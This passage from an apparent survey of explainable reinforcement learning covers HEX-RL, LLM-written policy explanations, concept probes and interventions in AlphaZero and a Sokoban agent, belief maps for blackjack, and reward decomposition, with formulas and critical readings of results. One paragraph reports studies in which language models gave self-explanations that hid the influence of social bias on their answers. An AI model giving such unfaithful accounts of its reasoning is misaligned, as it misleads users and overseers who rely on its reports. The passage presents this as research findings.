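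Das and colleagues exclude moves that matter only because of a later move, such as placing a pawn to capture a rook two moves later. In *Connect 4*, 49 per cent of the matched training examples had no concept, and their sentences described the move as generic.

### Facts that the agent attended to

The vocabulary can also be built into the agent. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. HEX-RL keeps a knowledge graph, a growing collection of facts written as subject, relation and object, such as "tree, in, forest". After each step, a language model answers questions such as "What am I carrying?" from the game's text, and HEX-RL uses the answers to update the graph.

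The agent divides the graph into four parts, covering the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and everything else, including locations. Its network assigns attention weights to the contents of each part and uses these weights to choose a command. To explain a command, the program takes the items with the largest weights and puts the corresponding facts into templates. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a bird's nest, for example, the explanation is that the egg is "interactable". This is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent took the egg instead of doing something else.

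It also leaves out long-term purposes. In *Zork*, the player must pick up a lamp early on, for no reward, to get through a dark place much later. Peng and colleagues therefore produce a second kind of explanation from hundreds of recorded games. They first look for steps that reliably come in a certain order. If the agent always took the egg before opening it, "open egg" is a possible reason for "take egg". Next, they keep the later steps that a language model trained on human games would predict. Finally, they keep those that share an object or place with the first step, or that matter for the score. The language model makes the explanations more natural but can make them less faithful, because it removes any step that mattered to the agent but that a human player would not have taken.

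Explainability had little effect on the agent's performance. Across nine games, it completed 28.2 per cent on average at the end of training, compared with 30.8 per cent for the best of four rivals. Its best scores during training were slightly higher than that rival's, at 35.8 per cent compared with 34.9 per cent.

Forty people, mostly unfamiliar with the games, then compared HEX-RL's explanations with phrases that a simpler agent had attended to in the game's text. They chose which explanation gave them more confidence in the agent's decision, which seemed more human and which made the decision easier to understand. They preferred the facts from HEX-RL's graph on all three questions, by statistically significant margins. The answers were closely related, with a correlation of 0.89 between seeming human and being understandable, so the questions may largely have measured one general impression.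 When people rated the two kinds of HEX-RL explanation from 1 to 5, the long-term ones scored significantly higher for making sense of the agent's actions in light of its goal, and about the same on everything else.

Peng and colleagues call the agent "inherently explainable" because the weights belong to the network that chooses the command. But attention weights need not identify causes, as experiments on language models had already suggested. HEX-RL's design gives specific grounds for this doubt. The network chooses a command from a description v of the situation, which it computes as:

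$$v=q+\sum_i\alpha_i\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ describes a part of the graph, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, and q combines the game's text with a summary of the entire graph. Every fact can therefore affect the decision through q, whatever its weight in the sum. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. In a simplified case where each fact's content is a single number, a fact with weight 0.7 and content 0.1 adds 0.07 to the score for "take egg", while a fact with weight 0.2 and content 2 adds 0.4. The explanation would cite the first fact, although the second added more to the score.

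One could test the explanation by deleting the cited fact from both the graph and the text and checking whether the agent types a different command. None of the main experiments in Peng and colleagues' paper does this. The graph can also be wrong, and they list errors in extracting facts among the main causes of unsatisfactory explanations.

### Explanations that a language model writes

Templates are rigid, and researchers now often use language models to write explanations instead. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train a decision tree to copy an agent's actions. For each action, they give a language model the series of tests in the tree that led to it and ask for an explanation. In one of their tasks, an engineer and a medic search a building for victims. An engineer who goes east may be looking for rubble to clear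 or for unexplored rooms. If the tests check only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues used agents that followed handwritten rules, so that they knew the right answers, and an expert judged explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023. For exploring agents in ambiguous situations, 90 per cent of the explanations gave the right strategy when GPT-4 received a path through the decision tree, and none did when it received a record of states and actions. Only 35 per cent of the explanations based on the path gave the right goal. The path could also make predictions worse. For rescuing agents with a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40 per cent of the time with the path and 75 per cent with the record. The results may also overstate how well the method works, because a decision tree can copy handwritten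 rules more easily than it can copy a neural network's policy.

A sentence produced this way can be wrong because the language model misreports the path or because the path misrepresents the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) checks for these errors separately, comparing a written account with the structured report it summarises and with the original record of what the agent did. The team behind the decision-tree method reports that using the path greatly reduces invented statements, which addresses the first error. This doesn't establish that the path represents the agent correctly, because the tree learns only from the agent's behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes SySLLM, which uses language models to summarise an agent's whole policy, and these summaries need both checks too.

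Explanation tools help a language model little unless it also checks its claims against the agent. In Kim and colleagues' Crafter experiments, these checks raised faithfulness from 0.14 to 0.46, while a model that used four tools without them scored only 0.17. The tools included one that estimates each feature's importance and one that edits the game state. The version with checks tested the doubtful claims in its draft, removed or rewrote those that failed, and left out or qualified those it could not settle. With the checks, producing an explanation required processing about 2.6 times as much text, and the team did not test whether people understood the agent better.

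The same team found that a language model's explanations can seem faithful merely because the agent or classifier it explains agrees with common knowledge. They asked the model to explain classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. On a test where guessing would score 0.5, the model without tools scored 0.74 and the method with checks scored 0.70. They then removed each classifier's most important feature, such as blood glucose for diabetes, and retrained it. The model without tools fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while the method with checks scored 0.71. A poor explainer may likewise score well on an agent that plays as people expect.

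Studies of language models that explain their own answers also give some evidence on whether explanations should come from the system itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions. Models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a system can have information about its decisions that an outside translator lacks, though its explanations can still leave some of it out. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed concepts in the questions to see which ones affected the answers, and found explanations that hid the influence of social bias.

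These studies test language models, whereas a game agent that outputs only moves cannot describe its reasons. Training a system to explain itself would not be a simple solution. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded language models for disclosing what affected their answers. One model that had learned to disclose the effect of random inserted words became somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion. Training in the opposite direction did not transfer, and a second model showed no such improvement.

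## AlphaZero and Sokoban: concepts found inside trained networks

A game agent's network computes thousands of intermediate numbers to choose each move. If some of these numbers correspond to concepts that people recognise, an explanation could draw on the agent's own computation. Designers of concept bottleneck models specify such concepts in advance, while other researchers have looked for them in agents that weren't designed to have any.

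### Reading a concept, and testing whether the agent uses it

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the trained network on many positions and record the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers z. They label each position with the true value of a concept, then search for weights w and a constant b that make a weighted sum of the activity match the labels:

$$\hat c=w\cdot z+b$$

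For a yes-or-no concept, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The agent's network stays fixed throughout. If the probe also predicts the concept on new positions, the layer contains that information in a simple form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept itself.

The main weakness of a probe is that it can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. In a paddle game, for example, a network's last layer might hold two numbers: the height of the ball above the paddle (z₁) and the displayed score (z₂). Suppose the network rates "up" at 3z₁ + 0z₂. A probe can read the displayed score perfectly by giving all its weight to z₂, but the score has no effect on the action, so an explanation that cited it would be false.

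Researchers can expose this by intervening on the network's activity. They change the numbers that encode a concept, keep the screen the same, and let the rest of the network run. In the example, adding 1 to z₂ changes nothing, while adding 1 to z₁ raises the rating of "up" by 3. In real networks, one number may help encode several concepts, so changing it to alter one concept can disturb the others. A large change can also produce activity that never occurs in normal play.

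### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its network could not have learned human concepts from human games. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies the network without the search.

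They took some of their concepts from the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores a position by adding up features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote 116 more, such as whether the player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. The network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 numbers. For every concept, the team trained a separate probe at each layer and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored numerical concepts by r², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

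$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m(c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

Here $c_m$ is the true value in position m, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average true value. If the true values are 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the probes' scores rose quickly from layer to layer and typically levelled off after layer 10. Probes trained on the raw position or on an untrained network did much worse, so the trained network had made the information easier to read. In a longer version of the paper released a year earlier, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers. Probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate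 in one move grew more accurate throughout the network, so the network computes something about the opponent's possible replies before the search begins.

Scores for other concepts, such as threats and the difference in piece counts, peaked early and then dropped in the later layers. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The probes never managed to read several concepts about pawns, perhaps because information about pawns is spread over many squares and the team had penalised probes for using many numbers at once.

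In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture halfway through an exchange because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search works differently, and its network has to take more account of such captures. The network's concept was thus close to Stockfish's but not identical, and an explanation using Stockfish's definition would be least accurate in these positions.

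The team connected concepts to the network's output by using the concept values to predict the network's estimate of the game's result. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful at about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached a similar view from the games before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it understood material better, and that the next big improvement was in king safety.

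All of this evidence is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They could not easily test for causation by editing the board, because changing one chess concept tends to change others. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving it out of danger puts the king in check, so no edit changes only whether the queen is in danger. They considered changing the network's activity instead, but warned that this might make its later computations incoherent.

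*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers of a different chess network, one of grandmaster strength, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy from deeper layers. For a yes-or-no concept that is true half the time, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Human concepts may therefore describe the early stages of the network's computation better than the stage that settles the move.

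### Concepts that human players lack

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without naming them first. To find concepts behind plans, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected.

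They represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer's activity. If $z_t^+$ is the activity t moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ is the activity at the same point in a rejected line, they look for:

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t$$

The norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it keeps most of them at zero. The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the alternative at every step. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy these conditions, so a working program needs a rule to exclude that solution. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find promising positions, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength and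 kept the positions where the versions disagreed about the best move.

Many of the resulting vectors fit only one position or represent something players already know. The researchers first filtered them by testing whether each could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected other positions whose preferred lines satisfied the same conditions, and looked for an earlier version that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. This requirement alone removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version to copy the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

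The second filter was for novelty. The team ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which the network's activity varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions. If the human directions left an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's left 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. They kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Human players may still have had the ideas that passed, because the filter only tests whether an idea is poorly represented in a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them.

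Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were then tested. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
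| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The gains in the table follow from the counts. The paper gives the last one as 6, which its own counts do not support.

Together, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number gains with this pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

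The study also had no control group of comparable players who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, or after studying unrelated lines. The second set may have been easier by chance, since the team divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only about a dozen at a time. The players may also have simply learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

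One puzzle shows what such a concept can explain. A grandmaster moved his bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. White can later give up the queen and come out better with that pawn advanced, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. This is a good explanation of why AlphaZero preferred g5 to e3, but it comes from the moves that AlphaZero's search explored. The vector adds only that the plan has something in common with plans in other positions, and the researchers find it hard to say what that is. They can show that the vector is related to known concepts, such as space and recapturing pieces, but the grandmasters had to learn from examples.

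None of these steps tests whether the concept produces AlphaZero's moves. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned from the moves in the selected positions, and the vector served only to select those positions. A direct test would weaken the vector's direction in the network's activity and check whether AlphaZero stopped choosing the plan. Outsiders can't easily run this test because DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code.

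### The plan inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues did run a test of this kind on an agent that plays *Sokoban*. In their version, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent is of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, and it has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its network has three layers of memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

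The team guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the team could label the squares only after each game had ended.

Each of their probes read the 32 numbers for one square at a time, so it had only 160 weights. The probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the activity of the eight neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the matching square. When the team drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps.

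The routes developed over successive updates. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some examples, the agent started on an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which allowed 15 extra updates. Over these updates, the arrows predicted what the agent would later do with steadily increasing accuracy.

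An agent could have such arrows in its memory without following them, so the researchers changed them. To make a square represent a chosen value k, they added the probe's weights for that value, $w_k$, to the square's activity g:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

In a simplified case, the activity at each square is two numbers, and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "never". The probe reads activity of (1.2, 0.5) as "up", because 1.2 is larger than 0.5. Adding the weights for "never" gives (1.2, 1.5), which the probe reads as "never".

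The team built levels with a short route and a long route to the solution. Without interference, the agent took the short one. They then added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step, and the vector for an arrow pointing to the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the agent walked the routes, and in the other it pushed a box along them. As a control, the team added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rate for each layer they changed.

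| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors diverted the agent in roughly 30 per cent of attempts in most conditions, though the rate varied greatly between sets of vectors. Disturbing the squares on the short route was therefore sometimes enough to divert it. The probe's vectors succeeded much more often, most clearly in the third layer. Each set of 200 levels consisted of rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

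Bush and colleagues also tested the agent every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The versions with more readable plans gained more from extra time to think before moving. This is another correlation, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

These results support an explanation such as "it stepped left because it was planning to go round and push the lower box to the far target." The plan was present in the network before the move, and changing it usually changed what the agent did. This is stronger evidence than attention weights or a translator's sentence. The plan also shows part of what the agent expected, because the arrows describe where the agent and the boxes will go.

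The arrows do not show why the agent preferred one plan to another. The evidence that it evaluates plans is mostly examples in which a poor route disappears, and no probe decodes a reason such as "this route traps the box". The box interventions in the third layer failed about a fifth of the time, so the decoded plan may be incomplete or the added vectors too crude. The method also depends on guessing the right concepts, which was easier here because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second kind of network that plays *Sokoban*, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

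### Clusters in Go and Breakout

In *Prism*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Thomas Pravetz tries to avoid guessing concepts in advance. He records a trained agent's network activity during play and divides it into 64 clusters of similar patterns. He then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. On a 7 by 7 Go board, this policy won 99.1 per cent of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, about the same as the original agent.

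Replacing the cluster number with another one changed the policy's move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. This shows that the clusters affect the new policy's moves, as expected, because the policy has no other input. It doesn't show that the original agent used the clusters, because the interventions didn't change that agent's network. The win rates are also weak evidence that clusters capture strategy, because one of the other agents put every position into the same cluster and its policy still won 98 per cent of its games.

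The method failed in Breakout, where the original agent earned 15.1 points per life and the policy based on clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. According to Pravetz, it failed because the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, and a cluster can group frames that look alike but require opposite moves.

The clusters also depend on the clustering program's random starting point. Runs from different starting points scored 0.214 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, although a more lenient measure showed more agreement. The clusters have no descriptive names either. Pravetz uses the label C16 for the cluster that mattered most for winning, without describing the positions it contains, so a user could learn that C16 was active but not what the agent had recognised.

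## Blackjack: recording what the agent expected to happen

Bush and colleagues could decode arrows showing where their Sokoban agent would go next because the agent kept a plan in its memory, laid out like the board. A Q-learning agent with a simple table keeps only its Q-values, each of which sums over possible outcomes without recording them separately. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that an agent's Q-values are generally not enough to recover its intended outcomes after training. They propose recording those outcomes while the agent learns.

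### Two routes, each worth 2

The proof uses an example in which an agent can take either of two routes and earns a reward of 2 on each. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so we can't tell from the value which one it expects.

For example, suppose the agent steps forward from the start square to a fork and gets no reward. Going left or right at the fork earns 1, and one more step on the same side reaches an exit, which earns another 1 and ends the game. Without discounting (γ = 1), stepping forward has a Q-value of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If a user asks why the agent stepped forward, "to reach the left exit" and "to reach the right exit" fit the Q-values equally well.

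The paper's abstract says that general post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, read the proof as a single counterexample, which shows that recovery sometimes fails but not that it always does. The reviewer was right about the theorem's scope, because it requires at least two policies that tie for best. If the left route gave slightly more reward, the Q-values at the fork would show that the agent goes left, and anyone with a map of the squares could follow the highest Q-values to the exit.

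The theorem also concerns only Q-values. Someone who knows how the agent breaks ties, or who kept a log of its training games, could work out its route.

But following the Q-values from square to square requires knowing where each action leads, and an agent's experience may have misled it about this. A low Q-value can mean that an action is bad or that the agent was unlucky the few times it tried that action. This problem can arise without ties, and it is a stronger practical reason for keeping a record during training.

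### A second table beside the Q-values

Yau and colleagues call their record a belief map. For each state and action it holds a table, H(s,a), with one entry for every move the agent might make later. The agent updates this table whenever it updates the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma Q(s',a^{*})-Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^{*})-H(s,a)\right]$$

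Here α is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes at each step, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ stands for a table with a 1 for the move just made and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are the same except that the first adds up rewards and the second counts moves. After training, each entry of H(s,a) is the number of times the agent expects to make that move, with later moves counting for less.

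Multiplying every entry of the belief map by the reward R for that move, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value exactly:

$$\sum_{x}H(s,a)[x]\,R(x)=Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equation holds before training. Suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the new H(s,a) by the rewards gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a^{*})\right]$$

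because the old H(s,a) times the rewards is the old Q(s,a), and H(s′,a*) times the rewards is Q(s′,a*). This expression is the new Q-value. The update leaves every other state and action alone, so the equation still holds for all of them. (One line of the published proof omits γ, which doesn't affect the result.) The argument assumes that each move always earns the same reward.

In the invented example, the two possible belief maps for stepping forward are different even though the Q-value is the same.

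| Later move | Reward | Map if the agent counts on the left | Map if it counts on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left at the fork | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right at the fork | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last step on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last step on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map times rewards | | 2 | 2 |

Counting future visits is an idea that goes back to at least 1993, when Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, a table of how often an agent following a given policy can expect to reach each state, with later visits discounted. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the same identity for this table as holds for the belief map: multiplying it by the rewards gives the Q-value. The belief map matters for explanation because it is trained on exactly the same steps as the Q-values, so the two agree even halfway through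 training, when both may be wrong about the game.

A belief map still loses some information because it holds averages. If the agent chooses between the routes at random, the entries for both sides settle near 0.5, and they don't show that the agent never visits both sides in one game. The map also takes a lot of memory. The standard taxi game, one of the paper's tests, has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries. A complete belief map has 3,000 times as many, or 9 million.

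### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

The induction works because an update changes one row of each table and moves both rows the same fraction of the way towards matching targets. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others, by amounts that depend on the network. If one network estimates Q and another estimates H, their errors will differ. Multiplying the map by the rewards might give 1.7 when the Q-value is 2, and such errors affect the targets for later updates.

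A user can check for such a gap by doing the multiplication. A large gap shows that the map and the Q-values disagree, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they agree, since very different maps can have the same total, as the two routes do.

### Blackjack, and the case for simply running the agent

In blackjack, the player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible, but loses immediately if they go over 21, or "go bust". One agent that Yau and colleagues examined had trained badly and stopped drawing too early. Its belief map showed that it expected to go bust if it took another card.

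Another reviewer asked what the map adds to forward simulation, which means starting the agent in some state, letting it play and recording what happens. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) had already used forward simulation to build explanations. A user might ask why a robot goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The system produces an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested. It then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that belong to only one of them, in terms such as "next to the monster". The system needs a model of where each action leads, which it can learn separately if the designers can't supply one.

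In blackjack, such a simulation can miss the reason for the agent's action. Suppose the agent holds 13, with no ace counted as 11. It doesn't draw, so simulating it from here gives no information about drawing. The user could force it to take a card, but the simulated card would come from the real deck, in which five of the 13 ranks (nine, ten, jack, queen and king) take the hand over 21. The simulation would therefore show a 38 per cent chance of going bust.

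The agent may have learned very different odds. If it drew on 13 only three times in training and went bust each time, and α is 0.5, the entry for going bust in its belief map rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. (This assumes γ = 1 and a separate state for "bust" whose own map is already complete.) With a loss worth −1, the Q-value of drawing is −0.875, so the agent stops. The true explanation is that it expects to go bust almost nine times in ten. A simulation can't supply that figure, because it shows what the game would do. A user who compares 0.875 with the simulation's 0.38 can see that the agent has learned the wrong odds.

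This answers the objection in principle, but the reviewer replied that anyone can engineer such a case. In its published summary of the reviews, NeurIPS also called the mismatch between the agent's picture and the real environment a major assumption, and asked for real-world evidence of it. A mismatch seems likely wherever an agent has rarely tried an action, but the experiments don't show how often it changes an explanation. When an agent has learned the game well, a simulation and a belief map should largely agree, and the simulation is much easier to produce.

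A second reviewer asked how anyone could confirm that the maps show real intentions. For a tabular agent, the algebra partly confirms it, because the map contains exactly the outcomes that went into the Q-value, and the Q-value decides the action. An experiment could also give the blackjack agent much more experience of drawing on 13, and check whether it starts choosing to draw as its expectation of going bust falls. This would be a better test than editing the map, which would prove nothing because the agent never uses the map to choose an action.

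The other two experiments were less informative. In cartpole, the map shows the cart positions and pole angles that the agent expects to pass through. Maps from a deep network were fuzzier than those from a table, and the reviewer who had asked about simulation wondered whether they showed anything more than that the agent was doing something reasonable. In the taxi game, the agent drives across a grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. Its maps mark the squares it expects to cross, and subtracting one map from another shows the squares that appear in only one of them. Yau and colleagues thought the deep network's maps revealed a bias in its routes, but the same reviewer couldn't see it in the figure. All three games are small, and the experiments did not test whether the maps help users.

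### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

A belief map can be too detailed for a user who only wants to know what reward the agent expected. Saulières counted 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes. Of these, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards. Most of those 10 use reward decomposition, which splits the reward into types that a person can name.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent with a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type of reward c. The agent adds these up and takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action $a_1$ to $a_2$, they subtract type by type:

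$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason against it. Suppose an agent in Lunar Lander compares firing the spacecraft's main engine ($a_1$) with doing nothing, and the differences are +4 for avoiding a crash, +3 for reducing speed, +1 for getting nearer the landing pad, −4.5 for fuel and −0.5 for tilt. They add up to +3, so the agent fires the engine.

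With many types of reward, such a list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the fewest reasons in favour that outweigh all the reasons against. Here the reasons against add up to 5. Avoiding a crash isn't enough alone, but avoiding a crash and reducing speed add up to 7. They then look for the fewest reasons against that show why both are needed. Removing the smaller of the two leaves 4, which fuel use, at 4.5, outweighs by itself. The explanation becomes "it fired to avoid a crash and reduce speed, despite the fuel", and leaves out the landing pad and the tilt.

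The parts must all describe the same future, and an earlier method, called HRA, breaks this rule. It trains each $Q_c$ as if the agent would always act to maximize that type of reward alone. In Cliffworld, a grid with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster, an HRA agent standing just below the treasure kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The separate Q-values show why. Going up earns 15 for the treasure and ends the game. Bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the treasure part is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The gold part is calculated as if the agent will go for the gold next. If a gold bar worth 10 is five steps further on (an invented distance), this adds 9.51, and the total is 24.36, more than the 15 for going up. But the agent can't take the treasure on its next move and also fetch the gold.

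The corrected method first finds the next action with the highest total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action. If the next move is up to the treasure, the gold part is 0, even though hitting the wall would be worth 14.85, because the agent goes up. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in tables, each part converges to its true value under the best policy. In Cliffworld, which was small enough for the true values to be calculated, the parts learned this way almost exactly matched them, while HRA's stayed far off.

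In Lunar Lander, the split showed that the rewards for landing safely or crashing had almost no effect on the choices of two agents that landed well. The agents were following shaping rewards, extra points that designers add to guide learning, here for low speed and closeness to the pad. HRA's agent favored crashing early because that avoided penalties for fuel use and other things. Its Q-values for some penalties were also large and positive, an error that a single total would have hidden. These values cannot be correct because the penalties are never above zero, and the team traced them to the program that adjusts the network's parameters.

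These were case studies aimed at experts. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach on 124 non-experts, using an agent that played a simple strategy game. Only those who saw saliency maps together with bars for the reward types understood the agent significantly better than a control group.

Unlike a belief map, the parts directly affect which action the agent chooses, and researchers have since used them to control the agent. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), the agent multiplies each part by a coefficient before adding them up, so setting a coefficient to zero removes that type of reward from its decisions. Removing a part this way can also test an explanation. In the invented lander example, removing the crash part changes the total from +3 to −1, and the agent no longer fires.

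Splitting the reward by type requires a reward with several types. In Pong, the only rewards are for points won and lost, so telling a user that the paddle moved up to win a point explains very little.

### Splitting it by time

Even a complete belief map can fail to show when the agent expects something to happen. In the toy ball game at the start, a guaranteed point two steps away and an 81 per cent chance of an immediate point both had a Q-value of 0.81. If the same final move wins the point in both cases, its entry in the belief map is also 0.81 each time. Temporal reward decomposition distinguishes them, giving 0, 0, 0.81 for the first and 0.81, 0, 0 for the second.

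Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the method with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the agent expects these discounted rewards:

| Step | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step later | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 steps later | 0 | 0.90 |
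| 3 steps later | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 steps later | 3.26 | 0.81 |
| Q-value | 3.26 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 before discounting. The drone flies down because it gets some of the reward sooner, but nobody could tell that from the values 3.26 and 3.52 alone.

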